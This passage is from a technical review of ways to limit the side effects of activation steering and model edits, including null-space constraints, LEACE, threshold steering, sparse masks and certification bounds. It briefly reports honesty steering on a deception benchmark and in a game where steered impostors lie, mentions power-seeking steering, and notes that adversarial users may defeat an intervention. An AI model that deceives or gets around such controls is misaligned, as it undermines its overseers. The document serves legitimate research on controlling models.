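Side effects generally shrink as steering becomes weaker, but not always in proportion to its strength. In the 67-behaviour study, the relationship was nearly linear at strengths that kept the text fluent. A statistical test detected curvature on 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but allowing for a curve improved the fit only slightly.

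If the target effect and the side effect are both proportional to steering strength, weaker steering shrinks them by the same factor and is no more selective. Suppose a vector raises the target behaviour by 1 point and another behaviour by 0.3 points. At half the strength, the increases are 0.5 and 0.15 points, so the side effect is still 30% as large as the intended effect. Improving that ratio requires a different vector or a different method.

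In the theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which assumes a perfect predictor, general damage to predictions falls with the square of the steering strength when that strength is small, so it shrinks faster than the strength itself. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions on real models raised scores on measures other than the target. In the 2B model, several steering vectors slightly improved MMLU accuracy at low positive strengths, and reversing the vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses.

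Both patterns can be described by a simple formula in which a benchmark score changes by 2α − 10α², where α is the steering strength. At α = 0.1 the score rises by 0.1 points, at −0.1 it falls by 0.3, and at 0.5 it falls by 1.5. The first term dominates at low strength and changes sign with α, but the second lowers the score in both directions and eventually outweighs any gain. Under this formula, a test at one low strength could suggest that steering helps, even though moderately stronger steering would lower the score.

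In Raj's results, stronger interventions tended to cause larger increases in the average loss on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82) and larger falls in GSM8K accuracy (0.57). These comparisons combine different models, behaviours and layers, so they do not show how loss and accuracy change when someone reduces the strength of one particular vector.

Two vectors in the same model can also have different side effects at the same strength. Ong and colleagues grouped the vectors for Gemma 3 12B by the greatest strength that kept the text fluent. Per unit of strength, the median vector with a limit of 0.02 changed other behaviours by an average of 5.03 points, compared with 2.24 for the median vector with a limit of 0.06. Over their full ranges, the two vectors changed other behaviours by about 0.20 and 0.27 points, so the second vector's total side effects were only about a third larger, although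 it was three times as long at its limit. A single cap on vector length would therefore allow some vectors to cause much larger side effects than others.

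## Can side effects be limited by design?

Researchers can design an intervention to limit its side effects instead of measuring the damage afterwards. Existing restrictions work, but each protects much less than the model's whole behaviour. Algebra can guarantee that an edit to one matrix leaves its outputs for chosen inputs exactly unchanged. Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the model, such as how sharply its outputs can curve as the intervention grows. Most claims that an intervention leaves other behaviour unchanged are based only on a sample of test prompts.

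### Edits that avoid protected directions

ROME limits how much an edit affects unrelated inputs but rarely prevents these side effects completely, so they can accumulate over many edits. *AlphaEdit* (2024) edits facts under a null-space constraint, which can reduce these side effects to zero.

The constraint starts from a set of keys to protect. A projection matrix P removes from any key the part that lies in the directions these keys span. For a protected key k, nothing remains, so Pk = 0. If the edit is ΔWP instead of ΔW, then

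(W + ΔWP)k = Wk

for every protected key. Apart from rounding, this equation holds exactly, however large ΔW is.

Suppose W is the single row (2, 3). The protected key (1, 0) gives an output of 2. The key (1, 1) gives 5, and the edit should raise this to 9. P keeps only the second entry of a key, so the update must have the form (0, c), and c = 4 gives W' = (2, 7). The output for (1, 1) is now 9, and the output for (1, 0) is still 2.

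Unprotected keys have no such guarantee. For example, the output for (0, 1) rises from 3 to 7. The edit disrupts unprotected keys more when the edited key resembles a protected one. If the key to edit were (1, 0.1), raising its output by 4 would require c = 40, and the output for (1, 1) would then rise by 40. The method cannot edit a key that lies entirely within the protected directions.

An edit to one matrix leaves a whole text unaffected only if the key at every token is protected. Keys depend on the preceding words, so a rephrased question can produce an unprotected key. If a method edits several layers, a change in an early layer can alter the keys that reach a later one. Protection can also preserve related answers that should change with the edited fact.

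A large set of protected keys creates a further problem, because it usually spans every available direction and leaves no room for an edit. A practical method can treat directions in which the protected keys vary very little as free. The guarantee then becomes a bound. Averaged over the protected keys, the squared change in output is at most

λ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the update and λ is the largest average squared extent of the protected keys along any free direction. With λ = 0.01 and an update of length 5, the average squared change is at most 0.25. A single key can change by more than that, and the bound grows with the square of the total update as edits accumulate.

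A fixed steering vector cannot satisfy this kind of constraint, because it changes every activation by the same amount. A steering rule can satisfy it by adding MPh to an activation h, where M is a trained matrix and P is a projection that removes the protected directions. The rule then adds nothing to activations that lie in those directions. AlphaSteer, a method by Leheng Sheng and colleagues, applies a null-space constraint to refusal.

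### Removing a concept with the least movement

LEACE, a method by Nora Belrose and colleagues, removes the linearly readable information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations with a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess.

For a concept that is either present or absent, this requires the average activation to be the same in both cases. Cross-entropy is a convex function of a linear classifier's scores, so replacing the scores in each class with their average never raises the loss. If both classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

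Let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the matrix that records how activations vary. LEACE replaces an activation x with

x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Removing the direction δ also makes the two averages equal, but usually moves activations further. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and δ is (1, 1). Removing the component along δ, measured from the overall average, moves activations by an average squared distance of 50.5. LEACE moves them by about 2. Like ROME, it uses an inverse matrix so that the change depends little on the entry that varies most for other reasons.

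Nonlinear traces of a concept can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose one entry is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is equally often 1 and −1 when it is present. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the entry shows whether the concept is present. Later MLPs are nonlinear and could compute something similar. Later layers could also recover the concept from other tokens if LEACE is applied to only some of them.

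The algebra is exact for the data used to calculate the averages, but the averages may differ again on new texts. The smallest change in activations also does not guarantee the smallest change in behaviour, because a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Acting only when needed

Another design intervenes only when the model's activations meet a condition. Conditional Activation Steering, by Bruce Lee and colleagues, uses learned condition vectors to detect categories of input, so a developer can set rules such as refusing only when the content is harmful.

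The two threshold methods from Herbster and colleagues make this decision for each token. Both use a linear classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones. The classifier provides a direction v̂ of length 1 and a threshold m. If a token's activation h extends a distance ρ along v̂, and ρ is below m, one of two rules applies:

Target rule: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

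Mirror rule: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Here s is a target position among the honest or compassionate examples, and α sets the strength. Activations at or above the threshold do not change.

Suppose m is 2, s is 5 and α is 1. Both rules move an activation at −1 to 5. The target rule also moves an activation at 1.9 to 5, but the mirror rule moves it only to 2.1. An activation at 3 stays where it is under either rule. With α = 0.5, the mirror rule moves every activation below the threshold to the threshold. This is a form of activation capping, which stops activations from passing a limit along a chosen direction.

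If no token in a text falls below the threshold, the steered model produces exactly the same output as the original, but how often ordinary text meets that condition has to be measured. Herbster and colleagues tested general abilities on MMLU and on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Adding a fixed vector lowered performance on all three, even at settings chosen for good results. The mirror rule preserved performance best. The target rule did nearly as well, except when it steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty.

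The exception arose because neutral text from the ability tests lay near or below the honesty threshold in Llama. The target rule therefore moved many tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. It moves a token just below the threshold all the way to the target, while the mirror rule barely changes it.

The two rules also differed in long conversations. The model repeated itself most with a fixed vector, both within answers and across turns, and its coherence fell over ten turns when it was steered towards compassion. Repetition stayed lowest with the mirror rule, and in the honesty conversations it stayed close to that of an unsteered model instructed to be honest.

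Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in MASK, a test of whether a model answers honestly, and in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew. The direction had not been built for either setting. In *Among Us*, they steered only the impostors.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Unsteered | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
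| MASK score after training on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |

The direction came from the model before its harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have altered it. But steering did not restore the original behaviour. In that comparison, the model scored 56.3% before the fine-tuning, well below its steered scores afterwards. Whether an intervention is "needed" also depends on the purpose. An impostor in the game is supposed to lie, but a rule that reacts to dishonest activations would still intervene.

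### Changing fewer coordinates

Restricting where a steering vector acts might also limit its side effects. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, train a vector together with a mask that sets some of its 4,096 entries to zero. Training adjusts the vector to make preferred answers more probable, and a penalty encourages zeros in the mask. The penalty grows when the share of zeros is below a chosen target and shrinks when the share is above it.

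Tests of the method used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 4 on how strongly they showed the steered behaviour.

| Behaviour | Dense vector | Masked vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 2.94 | 2.86 to 2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73 to 3.77 |
| Seeking wealth | 3.98 | 3.96 |

Doan and colleagues summarise their results as keeping 97% to 100% of the dense vector's effect with 10% to 30% of its entries. The 97% to 100% figure compares total scores rather than gains over the unsteered model, which makes the losses look smaller. The masks also kept more entries than the summary suggests. In the power-seeking test, masks meant to set 70%, 80% and 90% of the entries to zero actually zeroed 66%, 68% and 68%. In the tests on hallucination and on resisting harmful requests, they zeroed only 55% to 57%.

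Doan and colleagues also give a proof sketch that the share of zeros converges to its target, so this gap means that the training either did not meet the proof's conditions or stopped too early. Researchers therefore still need to check what a method produced, even when they have a theorem about the method.

Doan and colleagues' causal argument has a similar weakness. They conclude that a masked vector avoids off-target effects if the mask selects exactly the entries that carry the behaviour, but that condition is most of what the experiments would need to establish. As evidence, they report that 27% of the entries accounted for 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. However, the residual stream carries an added vector directly into the next layer, so the change should be largest where the vector was added, whether or not those entries carry the behaviour. The average changes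 they report, 0.0381 in the selected entries and 0.0174 overall, also imply a share of only about 58%, though they may have calculated the 94.3% on another scale.

They also do not test other behaviours or general abilities. The results show that many entries of a steering vector are dispensable, but not that removing them makes steering more selective. Zeroing entries can even create a side effect. Suppose a later neuron has incoming weights (1, −1). Adding the vector (1, 1) does not change its input, because the two contributions cancel. If a mask zeroes the second entry, the input rises by 1.

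### A certificate with three limits

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* states in advance what an intervention must achieve and what it must leave alone. An intervention earns a certificate if it meets three inequalities:

‖q − F‖ / (‖q‖ + ξ) ≤ ε

L_off ≤ δ

E ≤ κ

The list q contains the wanted change in a chosen score for each target prompt, and F contains the change the intervention produces. The tiny number ξ only prevents division by zero. If the wanted changes on two prompts are 3 and 4, and the intervention produces 2 and 4, the remaining error is 1/5, or 0.2. L_off is the average KL(original‖changed) on a separate set of prompts. The energy E is the average squared length of the added vectors, summed over the places where they act. The paper's reference limits are 0.4 for the error, 0.001 nats for the KL divergence and 2 for the energy.

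The procedure for finding an intervention has three steps:

1. Use gradients to predict how each candidate, such as one attention head at one token, would change the target scores.
2. Select a few candidates and calculate their strengths together. One method, Driver-OMP, repeatedly adds the candidate that best fits the remaining error. Another, Coverage-Driver, gives no extra credit for prompts already fully corrected, which favours candidates that help the rest.
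3. Run the changed model and accept the intervention only if it meets all three limits.

The main experiments followed only part of this procedure. Their fitting step for multiple-choice questions and refusal had no energy limit and no penalty for side effects.

### What the certificate tests found

The paper tested interventions on four behaviours, using up to eight places in the model. For the two-name sentences, the intervention had to make the model prefer the correct name. For multiple-choice questions, the model saw the correct option in the wrong position, and the intervention had to reproduce the scores from the original order. The other two interventions had to make the model favour positive words over negative ones, and words typical of refusal over words typical of compliance. The table gives results for Coverage-Driver. Each run used a different random sample of prompts or a different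 arrangement of the data.

| Task and model | Runs within the error limit, paired direction | Runs within the error limit, fixed direction | Average KL on 32 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 Small | 10 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Humanities questions, Qwen3-4B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.110 |
| Science and mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.128 |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 Small | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.011 |
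| Refusal, Qwen3-1.7B | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.009 |

A paired direction is the difference between the model's activations on the test prompt and on a version of it that already produces the wanted scores. Adding this direction at a strength of 1 replaces one activation with the other, as activation patching does. The successes therefore show that copying a few activations can reproduce an answer the model gives on another version of the prompt. No run met the error limit with a fixed direction averaged over training examples, which is what a user could apply to a new prompt. The ten successes on two-name sentences also used the same prompts for fitting and testing.

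None of the Coverage-Driver runs met the KL limit. Driver-OMP met it in four of eight refusal runs, but those interventions left about 93% of the wanted change undone. Intervening on one fixed attention head gave an average KL of about 0.0000005 on the same task, but had almost no effect on refusal. An intervention that changes very little can easily preserve other behaviour. Across the tasks with both measurements, no run met both the error limit and the KL limit, so none received a certificate.

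The averages also hid some large failures. For Driver-OMP on the science and mathematics task, the median KL was about 0.05 nats, but the worst prompt reached 17.7. Even a passing average of 0.001 over 32 prompts could include one prompt with a KL of 0.032. Two of the four successful refusal runs failed when every prompt had to meet the limit separately.

The paper also tested whether feedback could correct the steering strength. A controller measured the current score and changed the strength in proportion to the difference from the requested score. For multiple-choice questions, it changed the strength by 0.15 for each unit of difference. Coverage-Driver reached 93 of 96 requested scores with paired directions and 15 with fixed directions, though nine of those 15 were already close enough without steering.

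Such a controller works only if a stronger intervention raises the score. With fixed directions, the science and mathematics score rose consistently with strength in four runs and fell consistently in the other four. When the score falls with strength, the controller responds to a low score by strengthening the intervention, which lowers the score further. Refusal scores rose with strength in every run but never came within the error limit at the planned strength, so a score can move in a predictable direction without changing enough.

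Another experiment tested the choice of places separately from the choice of strengths. Intervening at the places Driver-OMP chose recovered about 99% of the wanted change on average when the researcher recalculated the strengths using the wanted answers to new multiple-choice questions, but only about 2% when everything was fixed in advance. Randomly chosen places recovered about 75% with recalculated strengths, so much of the success came from access to the answers.

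### Bounds for cases nobody has tested

A certificate covers a finite list of prompts and one set of strengths. The same paper proves a bound that could extend it to other strengths. Let Gβ be the change in scores that gradients predict for a set of strengths β. The true change then satisfies

‖F − Gβ‖ ≤ ½LE

where L limits how sharply the scores can curve for any intervention within the energy limit. Doubling every strength quadruples E, so the permitted error of the prediction quadruples too.

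Suppose the wanted change has length 5, so an error limit of 0.4 allows a remaining error of 2. If gradients predict an error of 0.5 and the energy is 2, the bound guarantees success when L is at most 1.5. With L at 3, the true error could be as large as 3.5, so the bound no longer guarantees success.

The bound is hard to apply because of L. The proof assumes that the scores change smoothly and that L holds throughout the permitted range, not just near zero. The experiments check the outcome by running the changed model and don't rely on the bound. Activation plateaus and neurons that switch a behaviour only at high doses suggest that L may often be too large for the bound to be useful. The theorem also covers only the target scores, so limiting side effects this way would require a similar bound for every other behaviour of interest.

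The paper's guarantee for Coverage-Driver is even narrower. An idealised version of the selection method achieves at least 63% of the best possible predicted coverage for a given number of candidates. The guarantee applies only to the gradient predictions, so the changed model could still miss its target.

Statistics can extend a test from a sample to new prompts without any assumption about the model's internals. If an intervention passes on all of n independent prompts, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

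1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 32 prompts, this limit is about 9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 prompts without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive, and that nobody used them to choose the intervention. A set of 32 exam questions is not a random sample of ordinary requests, and neither are the prompts of a user who is trying to defeat the intervention.
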